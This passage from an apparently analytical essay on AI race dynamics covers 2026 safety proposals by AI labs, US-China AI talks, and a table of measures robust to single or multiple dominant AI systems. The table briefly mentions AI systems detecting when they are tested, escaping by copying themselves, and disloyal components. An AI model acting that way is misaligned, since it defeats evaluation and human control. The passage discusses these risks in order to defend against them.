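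Amodei published more detailed proposals on 30 November. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to consider compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. He also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they can use a new model to develop the next one. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far an AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before each new threshold.

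Of these proposals, auditors and evaluators would make cheating in a race easier to detect. The dominance doctrine expects a small lead to become permanent because AI will improve AI, and a waiting period would slow that process. A limit on intelligence, if everyone obeyed it, would stop a leader from pulling far ahead.

All of them depend on how many developers they cover. Suppose a company trains a new generation every six months, each twice as capable as the last, and a waiting period stretches this to nine months. If every company waits, the leader keeps its relative lead and everyone has more time for safety. But a rival that starts at half the leader's level and doesn't wait can catch up in 18 months.

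Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to at least January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work, although smaller research projects continue. The six-week delay is evidence that a company will voluntarily give up some time, but it's too short to show what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

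David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance and makers of small custom models can't. If he is right, laws meant to prevent a race could reduce the number of developers and bring a singleton closer. Congress could exempt small models, but advocates of safety rules point out that customising them can remove their safeguards. Anthropic hopes to raise standards across the industry by competing at the front, but the blogger Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this also induces others to race towards superintelligence.

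Ya Libnan notes that there were no new laws by 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The companies had signed only the voluntary White House accord of 29 September. An accord like this, with no penalties, mainly helps companies that were already willing to be careful if others were too.

### The talks between the United States and China

A law in one country can't stop an AI race between two countries. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation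 and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. In the Chinese government's account, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. But Trump told other leaders at the summit that he opposed global regulation that could restrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States had tightened its chip export controls days earlier, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the meeting produced no major breakthrough.

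So the two governments are racing and cooperating at once. The incident channel could prevent one of them from mistaking an accident for an attack, and sharing test methods could make disasters less likely. Neither measure reduces what each side thinks it would gain by winning, which is b in the race game. The chip controls may raise b, because China could see them as a sign that the United States expects the winner to take everything. None of this brings the two countries closer to a merger, and they are behaving like powers that want to stay separate without going to war.

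### Measures that help in either future

Racing makes sense only for someone confident that one power will dominate and that its builders can control it. Sabotage helps keep the world multipolar but could start a war. The measures in the table have some value whether one system ends up in control or several do, so people who disagree about the argument from major transitions could still support them.

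| Measure | If one system ends up in control | If several remain | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing research on how to give AI the intended goals | The system is more likely to have those goals | Fewer countries lose control of their own systems | The same research can make AI more useful, and so speed up a race |
| Independent tests and evaluators inside companies | People can find bad goals while they can still correct them | Rivals can check that others are keeping an agreement | Some systems can tell when someone is testing them |
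| Preventing AI systems from copying themselves without permission | Escaped copies can't build up a rival power | Escaped copies can't compete with people for resources | It has to work almost everywhere |
| Giving each part of a system as few permissions as possible | A disloyal part can do less harm | An attack by a rival spreads less easily | It can make systems slower and less convenient |
| Incident channels and human control of weapons | War is less likely while one side pulls ahead | Accidents are less likely to escalate | Governments may not report honestly |
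| Agreed procedures for changing an AI system's goals | People can correct mistakes after it takes control | Partners can renegotiate without breaking an agreement | Whoever controls the procedure controls the goals |
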